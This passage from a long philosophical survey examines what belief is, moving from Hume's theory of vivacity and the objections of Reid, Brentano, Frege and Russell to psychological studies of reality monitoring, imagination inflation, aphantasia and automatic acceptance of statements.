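In *An Inquiry into the Human Mind* (1764), the Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid raised a problem that the Appendix doesn't solve. He asks us to consider three people's opinions about life after death. The first firmly believes in it, so on Hume's theory he has a lively idea of it. The second has no opinion, so his idea is faint. The third firmly believes that there is no such life. If his idea is faint, then a firm belief can go with a faint idea. If it is lively, then he is in the same state as the first person, and believing in an afterlife is the same as denying it.

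Reid thought one could equally well argue that loving someone is having a livelier idea of them than an indifferent person has. Hatred would then have to be a degree of either love or indifference, which is absurd. If someone replies that love contains an affection as well as an idea, we can say with equal reason that belief contains an assent as well as an idea. Brentano later defended a similar view. Reid also held that judgment and belief sometimes come before bare conception. In those cases, believing can't consist in strengthening a conception the person already had.

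The natural reply, as the previous section noted, is that the third person has a lively idea of something else, perhaps of death as the end of all experience. Powell, in *Hume's Treatment of Denial in the Treatise*, defends Hume against Reid and against Barry Stroud's later version of the objection. Powell has suggested that Hume could have explained denial as a lively idea with a contrary content. Nguyen, in *Can Hume Deny Reid's Dilemma?*, answers that this account would be viciously circular and that the texts suggest Hume didn't hold it. The account does seem to risk circularity. The idea of death as the end amounts to a denial of the afterlife only if the person takes the two to exclude each other. But taking them to exclude each other looks like denying that both are so, and denial is what the account was meant to explain.

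Hume could reply that contrary ideas displace each other, as the circle and the cross do in his example of the die, without any judgment that they conflict. That may be enough for the case of Ruth and Sam, since an image of a barrier across the road and an image of a clear road do compete. But in the Appendix Hume says instead that when we express incredulity about a fact, we mean that the arguments for it don't produce the feeling of belief. That is true both of someone who is sure the arguments are wrong and of someone who has weighed them and reached no opinion.

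The logicians of Hume's day could say that we deny something by separating two ideas. Hume had given up that answer. He thought "God is" contains only one idea, so an atheist has nothing to separate. Powell (2018), in *Locke, Hume, and Reid on the Objects of Belief*, notes how unorthodox it was to claim that a belief can lack a predicate. He also argues that one appealing objection to Hume depends on an account of judgment with sizable problems of its own. So Hume's difficulties don't show that the older logic was right.

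It is hard to say which idea is lively when someone believes something negative. Suppose Sydney opens the fridge and finds no beer. She has a vivid impression of a shelf with milk and a lemon on it. But the shelf also has no champagne or trout on it, and the vividness of her impression doesn't determine which of these absences she has a belief about.

Conditional beliefs raise a different problem. Sam believes that if the bridge is closed, the ferry will be full. He doesn't believe that the bridge is closed or that the ferry will be full, so on Hume's theory neither idea should be lively. Hume could say that Sam is ready to pass from the first idea to the second. That is plausible, but a person can be ready to do something without doing it, so Hume would be describing a disposition.

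General beliefs push Hume in the same direction. In the Gifford Lectures, Price gives the example that water expands when it freezes. People can believe this with no water in sight, and their sensations at the time are irrelevant to it. The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey proposed that someone who believes that all flames are hot has a habit of believing, of each flame they see, that it is hot. Price thinks Hume might have accepted this, but objects that beliefs can contradict each other and habits can't. If one person thinks whales are mammals and another thinks they are fish, at least one is wrong. Ramsey could answer that the two habits conflict because they would produce contradictory beliefs about the same whale. It is harder to answer Price's further point that a generalisation can be true or false, while a habit can only be useful or not.

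Abstract beliefs make it difficult to take "lively" literally. In the *Treatise*'s section on abstract ideas, Hume followed Berkeley in holding that a general idea is a particular idea attached to a word, which brings other particular ideas to mind as needed. Suppose someone wonders whether inflation hurts savers and pictures a price tag. Making the price tag brighter would not convince them. Price thinks that Hume knew this. He reads Hume as using "idea" for images, concepts and propositions alike, and as requiring only that we be able to produce suitable images when we need them. On this charitable reading, the whole thought that inflation hurts savers becomes lively, and the image doesn't matter. But then we need to know what it is for a thought to be lively.

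### What "vivacity" might mean

Hume himself had trouble answering that question. In another passage from the Appendix, he tries describing the feeling as "force, or vivacity, or solidity, or firmness, or steadiness", and then says that its true and proper name is "belief". His interpreters disagree about which of these words matter most.

Jacovides distinguishes two kinds of vivacity. One is the brightness of mental imagery, which *Dracula* may produce in abundance. The other, which he calls doxastic vivacity, is the distinctive feeling of a believed idea. The revised paragraph on poetry and the retraction both support this reading directly. Critics have worried that this distinction ruins Hume's account of causal inference, which needs impressions to pass on to ideas the quality that makes those ideas beliefs. Jacovides answers that impressions have both kinds of vivacity and can pass on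 both. He cites the Appendix, where Hume still says that an inferred idea approaches an impression "in its force and influence".

The theory may then become trivial, since it now seems to define a belief as an idea that feels like a belief. Jacovides replies that it still makes disputable claims, such as that every belief involves a feeling, which he himself doubts. He adds that Hume's wider account of how experience spreads the feeling from one perception to another is certainly not trivial. These replies show that Hume was still saying something substantial, but most of it is now about what causes belief.

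On a related reading, the feeling of belief belongs to thought and differs in kind from any sensory feeling. When we change a sensory quality, we usually change what we are thinking of. If we imagine a red apple and then make it green, we are imagining a different apple. But Sam can come to believe that the bridge is closed without any change in what he is thinking of. This reading also explains why Hume struggled to describe belief, even though he had introduced force and vivacity with little difficulty. It is consistent with his view that ideas copy impressions, because an idea could copy what an impression is of and still feel different in kind.

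But the reading requires thinking to have feelings of its own, which philosophers still dispute. A simpler explanation may be that Hume found belief hard to describe because any feeling is hard to describe. In the *Enquiry* he compares defining belief to defining the feeling of cold, or the passion of anger, for a creature that has never felt them.

Other interpreters start from what believed ideas do. Dauer, in *Force and Vivacity in the Treatise and the Enquiry*, describes commentators who take force to be a perception's causal power to produce passions and actions. Price points out that most of Hume's words, taken literally, describe capacities. A firm thing resists disturbance, and a kitten can be a lively creature even when it is fast asleep. Stephen Everson goes further and takes "force" and "vivacity" to be functional terms for a single property, although he thinks that we can detect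 that property by introspection (reported in Marušić 2010, *Does Hume Hold a Dispositional Account of Belief?*).

Everson can cite Hume's statements that belief makes ideas "weigh more in the thought" and turns them into "the governing principles of all our actions". His reading also fits poetry and fiction, since readers of *Dracula* don't usually act as if vampires exist. But Hume wanted the force of a believed idea to explain its influence on us. If having force just means having that influence, the explanation is circular. Everson must also explain away the many places where Hume calls belief a distinctive feeling.

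Loeb (2004), in *Stability and Justification in Hume's Treatise, Another Look*, gives priority to steadiness, reading Hume as holding that a belief is a disposition with a steady influence on thought, feeling and action. His evidence includes the passage where Hume says that believed ideas move us less than impressions do, but more than the idle images that "are always wandering in the mind". Loeb takes Hume to be stating there what belief is, not just describing its effects.

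An advantage of this reading is that Ruth can keep her belief about the bridge at lunch, when she has no idea of it in mind, because a steady disposition can last through the meal. The reading also suggests another way to separate poetry from belief, since a poem's images may be vivid but soon stop influencing us. Hume's best line in support of this distinction is in the paragraph he replaced, where he wrote that "the least reflection dissipates the illusions of poetry".

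Frederick Schmitt objects that belief aims at truth, which an account based on stability doesn't mention. Loeb replies that regulating beliefs by evidence requires reflecting on them. Hume thought that animals have beliefs but can't reflect on them in this way, so he couldn't have made such reflection part of what belief is. That is a good answer as far as Hume is concerned. The greater difficulty is that Hume lists steadiness and vivacity together as names for one feeling. According to Marušić, Loeb concedes that Hume sometimes uses words like "steady" for how a present state feels, but regards this use as secondary.

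Marušić argues that Hume had no dispositional account of belief, and she considers two things a disposition could be. It could be just a regular pattern in what a person does, as Gilbert Ryle thought. But Hume says that beliefs influence our passions and actions, and a pattern can't cause the actions that make it up. A disposition could instead be a real state of mind that produces the pattern. That state would be hidden from us, though, and Hume thought that we learn what causes what by experiencing cause and effect together. It would then be hard for him to explain how we all know something about the effects of our own beliefs.

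She also has a simple explanation of the passages about weight, firmness and influence. Pain makes people cry out and pull away, but it is something they feel at a particular time, not a tendency to do those things. A lively idea could likewise have all the effects that Everson and Loeb emphasise and still be a felt event. This is probably the best reading of Hume's text, because it accounts for those passages and also respects his repeated statement that belief is a feeling.

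It does commit him to an odd view of standing beliefs. Marušić distinguishes having a dispositional belief from being disposed to form a belief. Hume's traveller is disposed to believe, on seeing a river, that he would drown, but that doesn't mean he believed it while he was walking on dry land. By the same reasoning, Ruth doesn't strictly believe over lunch that the bridge is closed, and is only ready to believe it when she next thinks of it. When she does, her idea of the closure will need some present impression to enliven it. Hume could point to her memory of the man at the petrol station, since he let memories play that part. But if someone asks her about the bridge a month later, she may still believe that it was closed and have forgotten who told her.

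## Is judging something true a separate act from thinking of it?

Hume denied that believing involves a special act of judging. About a century earlier, René Descartes had made such an act central to his account of the mind. In the fourth of his *Meditations on First Philosophy* (1641), he argued that judging requires both the understanding, with which we only take in ideas, and the will, with which we affirm them, deny them or hold back. On this view, Ruth and Sam can understand the man at the petrol station equally well, and Ruth believes him because she has also affirmed what she understands.

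Descartes wanted to explain how people can make mistakes if the God who made them doesn't deceive them. He thought that merely having an idea involves no error, and that we go wrong because the will reaches further than the understanding. We understand only a few things clearly, but we can affirm or deny anything that comes to mind. His remedy is to withhold judgment until the matter is clear. In his view, someone who affirms what they don't clearly understand misuses their freedom even if they turn out to be right, because they reached the truth by chance.

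This doesn't mean that we can always believe what we like. When Descartes asked himself whether he existed, he "could not but judge" that he did, because great clearness in the understanding was followed by a strong inclination in the will. He thought that the less indifferent he was, the more freely he judged. But when he had no reason to prefer either side, as with the question whether his mind and body were the same thing, he thought he could affirm, deny or make no judgment. That makes it hard to see why Sam can't earn the thousand pounds. His evidence is far from clear, so on Descartes' account he should be able to affirm that the bridge is closed.

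Spinoza denied that judging an idea true is a separate act from having it. In Proposition 49 of the second part of his *Ethics* (1677), he argued that the only affirmations and denials in the mind are those that ideas involve simply by being ideas. He thought that people who disagree treat ideas as "mute pictures on a panel", which do nothing until somebody approves them.

Spinoza's proof uses the example of a triangle. Nobody can affirm that a triangle's angles equal two right angles without having the idea of a triangle, and, he claimed, nobody can have that idea without affirming this. Since neither can exist without the other, he concluded that the affirmation is nothing more than the idea. He added that he had picked the example at random, so the result must hold for every affirmation. The example isn't representative, though. Perhaps anyone who fully understands triangles accepts the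 theorem, but a person can fully understand what it would be for a bridge to be closed without accepting that it is.

Spinoza's example of the winged horse is more persuasive. He thought that a child who imagined a winged horse, and had nothing else in mind, would take the horse to be there because the child would have no reason to doubt it. Adults doubt it because they have other ideas that exclude the horse's existence, or because they notice that their idea of it is inadequate. In his view, suspending judgment is just noticing this inadequacy, and it takes no act of free will. Spinoza pointed out that nobody supposes a dreamer can freely decide to suspend judgment about a dream, yet people do suspend judgment when they dream that they are dreaming.

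If Spinoza is right, Ruth believes the man simply by understanding what he tells her, while Sam has the further thought that the man is joking. This explains why believing usually takes no effort and why Sam can't do it for money. Psychologists have since tested whether people accept what they understand before they doubt it. Even if they do, some cases are hard for Spinoza to explain. If someone rang Sam's cousin in Lisbon and asked whether the bridge was closed, the cousin would understand the question and form no belief, though nothing the cousin knows rules out a closure. Spinoza would say that the cousin notices how little they know. That is plausible, but he would need to explain why noticing one's ignorance prevents an idea from becoming a belief, since it doesn't contradict the idea.

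### Brentano's two ways of judging

In *Psychology from an Empirical Standpoint* (1874), Brentano argued by elimination that judgment is one of the basic kinds of mental act. *Brentano's Theory of Judgement* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2000) sets out the options he considered.

Perhaps a belief differs from a mere thought only in what it leads to. Bain held that beliefs are the ideas that dispose us to act. A belief would then differ from other ideas as a husband differs from a bachelor, only in how it is related to something else. Mill objected that this is incomplete. If Ruth's thought makes her turn the car round and Sam's leaves him driving on, something about their states of mind must explain why. Brentano agreed, and concluded that the difference lies within the mental act.

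Brentano argued that the difference between judging and merely thinking of something can't lie in the content, since wondering whether there are red trees has the same content as judging that there are. That left Hume's answer, that the difference is the strength or vivacity of the idea. At first Brentano only insisted that a strong idea is still not a judgment, which was unlikely to persuade anyone who disagreed. He gave a better argument in the second edition. If a belief were a stronger version of a mere idea, both would fall on one scale. But how convinced a person is and how intensely something appears to them are different quantities. For example, an astronomer may be certain of a star that she can barely see, and no increase in its brightness would measure an increase in her conviction.

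The argument succeeds against the view that belief is the brightness of a mental image. It is weaker against the view Hume reached in the Appendix, where the feeling of belief may have its own scale. A defender of that view could say that merely thinking of something is the zero point on that scale.

Brentano's positive account works best for disbelief. He held that judging takes two forms, acceptance and rejection, and that both can be directed at the same object. On this view, Reid's three people can all have the same idea of an afterlife, while one accepts it, another rejects it and the third only thinks of it. The account also helps explain how Sydney, at the empty fridge, can think of beer and reject it without having a lively idea of its absence.

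His account explains less well the person who weighs the evidence and suspends judgment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes him as holding that when someone uncertainly asks about a thing, it is merely present to the mind. On this view, Friedman's agnostic, who has seen that the evidence is missing, is in the same position as the reader interrupted by the plumber.

Brentano also thought that we accept and reject things, such as a striped zebra, rather than propositions. Kriegel, in *Brentano on Judgment*, compares this with believing *in* something, as a child believes in Santa Claus. Someone who believes that some zebras are striped accepts a striped zebra, and someone who believes that all zebras are striped rejects an unstriped one. Brentano held this view partly because he agreed with Hume that existence is not a further idea. Judging that the Pope is wise requires accepting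 the Pope, and accepting the Pope is enough for judging that he exists, so existence doesn't have to appear in the content of the judgment. Hume had concluded from much the same point that judging isn't a special act, but Brentano concluded that the act of accepting is what commits us to a thing's existence.

Mill agreed with Brentano only up to this point. He wrote to Brentano that belief in an elephant can only be the belief that there is such a thing as an elephant, which has a subject and a predicate. Brentano's best reply drew on perception. When a dog chases a canary, it takes the canary to be real, but it would be strange to say that the dog applies a concept of existence to the bird.

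It is less clear that seeing is a kind of judging. If someone convinces you that you are hallucinating, you may still see the canary without taking it to be real. In later work Brentano answered that you then accept the bird and also reject it by a higher judgment, much as a person can keep loving something while a greater love restrains that feeling. This answer is close to Spinoza's, because acceptance comes with the perception and doubt has to be added.

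### If it is raining, the match is off

The German logician Gottlob Frege separated content from judgment, and most later philosophers have followed him. In his essay *Thoughts* (1918), he distinguished grasping a thought, judging it to be true, and asserting it. By a "thought" he meant roughly what this account has called a proposition. Sam grasps the thought that the bridge is closed. Ruth grasps it and also judges it true, which she could do without telling anyone. If she tells her sister on the phone, she asserts it.

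The distinction matters most when one thought is part of another. Suppose Ruth's sister is a cricketer, and Ruth reasons as follows.

1. If it is raining, the match is off.
2. It is raining.
3. So the match is off.

Someone who accepts only the first line has judged that if it is raining, the match is off. They haven't judged that it is raining or that the match is off, and may accept the line on a cloudless morning. In the second line, Ruth does judge that it is raining.

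If judging were part of the content of "it is raining", anyone who accepted the first line would already have judged that it was raining, and the second line would be superfluous. The words must mean the same after "if" as when they stand alone, because the argument is plainly valid. If their meaning changed, the argument would be no better than one that uses "bank" for a riverside in one line and for a lender in the next. So the same content must occur in both lines, and Ruth judges it only in the second. The British philosopher Peter Geach later named this "the Frege point".

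Frege's argument shows that a person can think something without judging it true. This counts against Spinoza if he meant that to have a thought is always to affirm it. It doesn't rule out the weaker view that people accept a thought when it comes to them by itself and nothing opposes it. Nor does it show that Ruth first considered the closure neutrally and then approved it.

Brentano's theory can handle this example too. Kriegel reports how Brentano and his student Franz Hillebrand rewrote such arguments without propositions. Accepting the first line means rejecting rain without a cancelled match. This correctly leaves Ruth neither accepting nor rejecting rain by itself. She then accepts rain, and may conclude by accepting a cancelled match. As far as Kriegel knows, nobody has fully extended the method to the rest of logic.

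A "not" inside an "if" clause is harder for Brentano to explain. A person can accept "If it isn't raining, the match is on" during a downpour, so the "not" can't express an act of rejecting rain. It must be part of the content. If we add the premise "It isn't raining" and conclude that the match is on, the argument is valid only if the "not" is part of that premise's content too. Frege used a similar example, about whether an accused man was in Berlin, to argue that we need only one way of judging. To disbelieve that it is raining is to judge that it isn't.

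Brentano could answer, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, that this concerns only the sentences we use. For every rejection there is a sentence that is true exactly when the rejection is correct, but that doesn't make the rejection a kind of acceptance. The reply is fair, but his own theory still needs negative contents. On that theory, someone who believes that all zebras are striped has to think of an *unstriped* zebra before rejecting it. Once the content can include "not", a second act of judging seems unnecessary. As Geach put it, "Believing, like seeing, has no polar opposite".

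Frege's answer also gives Hume's defenders the reply to Reid that they lacked. The "not" is part of what the man who denies the afterlife believes, so we needn't explain his denial by saying that he takes two other ideas to exclude each other. But this requires the content of a belief to have a logical structure, and a mental image has no obvious place for a "not".

Some recent philosophers think that Frege separated content and judgment too sharply. In *Propositional Content* (2015), Peter Hanks asks what makes the thought that the bridge is closed more than a list of two items, the bridge and being closed. He answers that a thinker unites them by predicating the second of the first, and that doing so already commits the thinker to the bridge being closed, so anyone who predicates "closed" of an open bridge has made a mistake. In "if it is raining", he says, the surrounding sentence cancels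 the commitment that predication normally carries. Similarly, when an actor announces on stage that the theatre is on fire, the performance prevents his words from counting as a warning.

Indrek Reiland replies with a dilemma. If cancelling the commitment undoes the predication, nothing unites rain with the present weather in the "if" clause, and Hanks loses his explanation. If the two remain united without the commitment, a person can think that it is raining without taking a stand, which is what Frege said. François Recanati, in *Force Cancellation* (2019), tries to escape the dilemma by treating the "if" clause as a simulated assertion. This may describe well what speakers do, and children may even learn to suppose things by pretending to assert them. But when Ruth simulates asserting that it is raining, there must be something in particular that she simulates asserting, and she isn't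 committed to it. So the distinction between thinking of something and judging it true seems to survive, though Hanks may be right that judging is the basic case and that merely supposing something is a later, more sophisticated achievement.

### Russell's belief-feelings

In *The Analysis of Mind* (1921), Russell accepted the distinction between content and attitude but still agreed with Hume that belief is something felt. Of the attitudes people can take to the same content, such as "an egg for breakfast", he counted three as kinds of belief: memory, expectation and bare assent, which involves no reference to a time.

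Russell thought that the content of a belief might be a complex of images, and that the same images could occur when a person remembers that it was raining and when they merely assent to "rain occurs". He thought the two cases differed in the belief-feeling. He didn't claim that he could analyse these feelings into sensations, but he left open that someone might. He also suggested that there could be feelings for "or", "if" and disbelief.

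That gives him an easy answer to Reid, but the difficulty about "not" returns. Someone can accept "If it isn't raining, the match is on" without disbelieving anything about the rain, so "not" can't contribute a feeling of disbelief there. A feeling for "if" has the same problem in "If the match is off if it rains, we should take a book", where the second "if" is part of what the speaker is only supposing.

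Russell also required a specific relation between the belief-feeling and the content, the one we express by saying that the content is what someone believes. It isn't enough for the two to be in the mind together. Ruth may remember what the man told her while she wonders whether the ferry is running. If being together were enough, her feeling of memory would make her remember that the ferry was running too.

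This admission matters because the relation now separates what Ruth believes from what she is only considering, yet Russell describes that relation in terms of believing. Hume had avoided the problem by treating the feeling as a way of having the idea.

Russell thought little in his view was new except the different kinds of belief-feeling, and he quoted James, who had called belief a sort of feeling closer to the emotions than to anything else. James noticed that alcohol and nitrous oxide strengthen the sense of belief, and that a man who has inhaled the gas may be filled with conviction but unable to tell what he is convinced of. If that report is accurate, it supports the existence of a belief-feeling, but it also shows that a person can have the feeling strongly without thereby believing anything in particular.

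### Does a standard of truth set belief apart?

Perhaps belief differs from other attitudes in the standard it has to meet. Nishi Shah and David Velleman observe in *Doxastic Deliberation* (2005) that asking whether to believe something leads immediately to asking whether it is true. If Ruth asks herself whether to believe that the bridge is closed, she turns at once to whether it is closed. Asking whether to imagine it closed, or to assume so for planning, doesn't lead her to that question in the same way, because she may have good reasons to do either even if the bridge is open.

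They explain this by proposing that the concept of belief includes the norm that a belief is correct if and only if it is true. Someone who asks whether to believe something is already thinking of the attitude as a belief, and so applies that standard. This would also explain why the thousand pounds doesn't influence Sam's deliberation. The money is a reason to want the belief, but it has no bearing on whether the bridge is closed.

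The main difficulty is that belief may not be the only attitude with this standard. David Owens, in *Does Belief Have an Aim?* (2003), pointed out that guesses aim at the truth too. A quiz contestant's guess that Dover is the capital of Delaware is correct if and only if Dover is the capital, and she may not believe that it is. The standard therefore separates believing from imagining but not from guessing.

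Shah and Velleman hold that a belief must not only answer to the norm but also be regulated for truth to some degree, which roughly means that evidence tends to produce, sustain and remove it. A contestant will settle on a guess when her evidence has run out, while a belief usually needs more support than that. This looks like the right direction, but now a pattern of causes distinguishes belief from other states, and the norm is a standard for evaluating the states that fit the pattern. The regulation also has to be fairly weak, since a parent who believes against the evidence that their son is innocent still has a belief, even if it is a bad one.

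### Whether the act explains belief

The case for distinguishing judgment from content is strong, and the rain argument is the best part of it. It is much less clear that the distinction requires an *act*. Saying that Ruth believes the bridge is closed because she has judged it to be closed explains little unless we can also find out what judging is. Brentano accepted that judgment can't be explained in other terms, but he thought that inner perception reveals it clearly to anyone who attends to their own judgments.

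That appeal is weak. When Ruth hears the man's answer, she notices his words and perhaps some annoyance about the detour, but she needn't notice any act of accepting what he told her. People do sometimes notice making up their minds, as a juror might after a long trial, but Hume treated such cases as exceptions. If every belief begins with an act of judging, most of these acts go unnoticed, and we need some other reason to think they occur.

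Mill's argument against Bain shows that if Ruth is disposed to turn back and Sam isn't, something in them must account for the difference. But this could be a lasting state that neither can observe, such as the way their memories store the man's message and keep it available for use. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a common modern view on which a representation counts as a belief if it is ready for use in drawing relevant conclusions and in working out how to get what one wants. A defender of judgment could accept this and say that judging is the event that makes a representation ready in this way. "Judgment" would then be more than a name, since we could say what the event changes. But the readiness would explain the difference between Ruth and Sam, and it would do so equally well if it came about without any act.

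The act of judging also can't be the belief Ruth still has over lunch. The judging is over by then, so her standing belief must be something the act left behind. She could lose that belief by forgetting it, without ever judging that the bridge was open.

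## What does psychology show about vividness, understanding and belief?

Hume held that ideas we believe are livelier than ideas we don't, and Spinoza held that people affirm any idea that comes to mind unless another idea opposes it. Psychologists have tested two related claims, that vivid images make people think something is real or actually happened, and that people accept a statement as they understand it and can reject it only afterwards.

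### Stripes in the noise

Psychologists call the ability to tell what is real from what one has imagined "reality monitoring". Some use that term only for memory and call the ability "reality testing" in perception, as *The Generative Adversarial Brain* explains. In 1910 Mary Cheves West Perky asked people to picture various objects on a wall, and secretly projected faint pictures of the same objects onto the same spot. None of them noticed the projections, and they believed they were imagining what they saw.

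A trick like this works only once on each person, because people who learn that real pictures may appear start looking for them. So Dijkstra and Fleming (2023), in *Subjective signal strength distinguishes reality from imagination*, recruited many people online and gave each a single surprise trial. Participants imagined a set of stripes, tilted left or right, while watching flickering visual noise. After each of ten trials, they rated the vividness of their image from 1 to 5. On the tenth trial, real stripes slowly appeared in the noise, faint enough to miss. The stripes had the tilt being imagined for 146 people and the other tilt for 126. After the usual rating, participants had to say whether the stripes had been on the screen or only in their imagination.

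In the group whose real and imagined stripes matched, 41 per cent said that the stripes were real, compared with 25 per cent in the other group. Within the matching group, people who said "real" had rated their own images as more vivid, with an average of 3.12 against 2.16, a difference of about three-quarters of a standard deviation. In a second experiment, with 339 people, nothing appeared on the tenth trial. The 40 who reported stripes anyway had an average vividness rating of 2.8, compared with 2.29 for the rest.

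These results fit a simple model in which the strengths of imagination and perception add up. People experience a single strength, *V* + α*X*, where *V* is the strength of the imagined pattern, *X* is the strength of the pattern on the screen, and α is the weight given to visual input. They judge the pattern real if the total exceeds a threshold *T*. On this model, people seldom mistake daydreams for facts because their mental images are usually too weak to reach the threshold. If people instead discounted whatever they were trying to imagine, as Perky's subjects seemed to, imagining matching stripes should have made them less likely to say "real".

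In Nautilus' *The Fine Line Between Reality and Imaginary* (2021), Dijkstra wrote that a study she had run with Fleming affirmed that Hume "was right all along" about how hard it can be to tell reality from imagination. The comparison is fair up to a point, since Hume thought that ideas can come close to impressions in fever or madness, and the model gives a reason why they might.

But Dijkstra and Fleming didn't vary vividness directly. They varied whether the patterns matched and found that the vividness ratings correlated with the answers. Someone who half suspected that something was on the screen might have rated their image higher for that reason. Yet in the matching group, the people who attributed the real stripes to imagination had given *higher* ratings on the earlier trials than those who recognised them (2.48 against 2.11). Dijkstra and Fleming suggest that vivid imagery makes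 it harder to settle on a threshold that separates imagination from perception. If they are right, vivid images don't simply make a person readier to take things for real.

Researchers also dispute how imagining affects perception. Imagining a faint pattern might help people see it, or it might just make them need less evidence before saying it is there. Dijkstra, Mazor and colleagues (2021), in *Mistaking imagination for reality*, found in three experiments that imagining a pattern made people readier to report that same pattern. Reeves (2026), in *Imagery*, points out that older experiments mostly found a loss of sensitivity, with little change in readiness to report. He proposes that a matching image strengthens a faint signal but adds noise that grows with the signal, so imagining helps people see faint things and hinders them with clearer ones. In his own experiment, the point at which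 imagining stopped helping and began to hinder did not depend on how vivid the image was. He also argues that vividness can't be the only sign of reality, because people can vividly imagine impossible objects and can often move an image about at will.

In 2025 Dijkstra and colleagues tried a similar task in a brain scanner, described in Scientific American's *How the Brain Tells Imagination from Reality*. Participants imagined stripes while looking at static, then said whether there were really stripes on the screen. There were half the time. Again they said yes more often when the pattern they were looking for was the same as the one they were imagining. Activity in the fusiform gyrus, a region near the temples, predicted whether they would take a pattern for real, even when they had only imagined it. The researchers think that another region, the anterior insula, compares this signal with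 a threshold and produces a yes or no. Scans like these show only that the activity and the judgment are correlated. Dijkstra says that to test whether one causes the other, somebody will have to stimulate the fusiform gyrus and see whether things then seem more real.

If this account of the brain is right, belief is hard to equate with vividness, because the verdict depends on a threshold as well as on the strength of the signal, and the threshold can move. Dijkstra told Scientific American that someone who imagines a pink elephant very vividly probably still won't think it real, because they know that pink elephants don't exist. Perky's subjects may have set their thresholds high because, in 1910, it didn't occur to them that anyone could be projecting pictures onto the wall. So the same strength of experience could lead one person to say "real" and another to say "imagined". *Why do we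 need imagination–reality monitoring?* (Dijkstra, Fleming and Shea, 2026) treats vividness as one cue that people may weigh along with others, such as whether they feel in control of the image.

People can experience something as real without believing that it is. Dijkstra, Mazor and Fleming (2024), in *Confidence ratings do not distinguish imagination from reality*, mention lucid dreams, in which everything looks real but the dreamer knows it isn't.

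### Imagining a childhood accident

Hume was mainly interested in beliefs about things that people aren't perceiving, and memories are closer to those than stripes on a screen are. Maryanne Garry and her colleagues devised a procedure in which people rate, on an eight-point scale, how likely it is that each of 40 childhood events happened to them. *Creating Memories for False Autobiographical Events in Childhood* gives getting stuck in a tree and putting a hand through a window as typical examples. Two weeks later, the participants imagine some of the events they had rated unlikely. The experimenters then pretend to have lost the forms and ask everyone to fill them in again. People become more confident that the events they imagined really happened, an effect known as imagination inflation.

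The effect has held up fairly well. Dudek and Polczyk (2025), in *Memory distrust and imagination inflation*, found it again in a preregistered study of 279 people. Each person imagined three events chosen at random from six, and the other three served as a comparison. Contrary to Dudek and Polczyk's prediction, people who distrusted their memories were no more prone to the effect, even when something alerted them to the difference between remembering and imagining.

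The random choice of events matters because of an objection that Pezdek and Eddy raised in 2001. If you ask people again about the events they rated lowest, the ratings will tend to rise whatever happens in between, since some were low by chance. But this effect should also raise the ratings of events that nobody imagined, so if the ratings of imagined events rise further, chance isn't the whole explanation.

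It is less clear whether vividness is what makes people more confident that an imagined event happened. Imagining an event also makes it familiar, and people may take how easily it comes to mind as a sign that it happened. Sharman, Garry and Beuke (2004), in *Imagination or Exposure Causes Imagination Inflation*, found that confidence also rose when people merely paraphrased a description of the event. If vivid images were responsible, people with vivid imagery should be the most susceptible, but Dudek and Polczyk cite one study that found this and three that didn't.

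A rise in confidence is also much less than a belief. Someone who moves from 2 to 3 on the scale still thinks they probably never put a hand through a window. Some people do go further, and *Epistemic innocence and the production of false memory beliefs* lists full episodes of recall among the possible results of imagining something that never happened. In a study by Hyman and Billings that Dudek and Polczyk describe, about a quarter of the students developed false childhood memories after interviews in which the experimenters encouraged them to picture an invented event. But the experimenter had also mixed the event in with true ones supplied by the students' families, which gave the students a reason to believe in it that Hume would have called testimony.

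### People who can't picture anything

Some people have no mental images, or say they have none. In 1880 Francis Galton asked acquaintances to picture their breakfast tables, and some of them, including scientists, didn't know what he was talking about. The condition is now called aphantasia. According to *Measuring the Subjective Signal Strength*, about 1 per cent of people have it, and about 6 per cent have unusually vivid imagery.

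Suppose Ruth has aphantasia, so she can't picture the barrier across the road. She can still believe that the bridge is closed, turn the car round because of it, and argue about which detour to take. If ideas are mental images and beliefs are vivid ones, she shouldn't be able to believe anything about a bridge that is out of sight. People with unusually vivid imagery should also be unusually sure of things, and there's no obvious sign that they are.

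*Vividness of mental imagery* raises the worry that some people get low scores because they are confused about what it means to "see" an image. The lowest answer on a popular questionnaire is that one only "knows" that one is thinking of the object, and a person with ordinary images might choose it because they don't literally see anything. Keogh and Pearson (2018), in *The Blind Mind*, found evidence beyond these reports. They showed people a different pattern to each eye, which makes the two patterns compete. Most people are more likely to see one of the patterns if they imagine it beforehand, but trying to imagine it made no such difference for people who said that they had aphantasia. The argument against Hume holds even if only a few of these people really lack imagery.

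Perhaps Ruth could have images without being aware of them. Fleming and Dijkstra suggest in *A neuronal basis for mental imagery* that the exact format of the brain's activity during imagery may affect whether the imagery reaches awareness. This wouldn't help Hume much, because he thought that people feel the liveliness of their ideas, and an image that Ruth doesn't notice can't feel lively to her. A defender of Hume could call the image "lively" because of its effects on what she does, but then the fact that it is an image no longer explains anything.

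So aphantasia is strong evidence against reading Hume's "ideas" as pictures. It is weaker evidence against Price's broader reading, though even Price required people to be able to produce suitable images when they need them, and Ruth can't. It isn't evidence against the revised account in the Appendix if belief is a feeling of its own kind, since Ruth may still feel quite convinced about the bridge.

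### Does understanding come with acceptance?

According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, Spinoza's modern followers hold that people accept a statement automatically, even if they aren't paying attention to it, and that rejecting it is a later step that takes effort and working memory. Their opponents, the Cartesians, hold that accepting and rejecting are similar steps that both come after understanding the statement.

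Daniel Gilbert and his colleagues saw that they could test these views against each other by interrupting people. If Spinoza is right, someone distracted just after understanding a sentence will already have accepted it and may never reject it. If Descartes is right, the distraction should disrupt accepting as much as rejecting.

Gilbert, Krull and Malone (1990), in *Unbelieving the Unbelievable*, gave people sentences about made-up words from another language, such as "A monishna is a star". Shortly after each sentence, the word "true" or "false" appeared on the screen. Sometimes a tone then sounded, and the participants had to press a button at once. In a later test, this interruption made them more likely to remember false sentences as true, but not more likely to remember true sentences as false.

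*You Can't Not Believe Everything You Read* (Gilbert, Tafarodi and Malone, 1993) used a more lifelike task. Participants read reports of two crimes, knowing that any statements in red were false. The false statements made a crime sound worse for some readers and milder for others. Half the readers also had to watch for certain digits on the screen. Everyone then recommended a prison term. The distracted readers were much more influenced by the false statements, and gave longer terms when those statements had made the criminal look worse. This is a better measure of belief than a memory test, because the readers used what they had read to make a decision.

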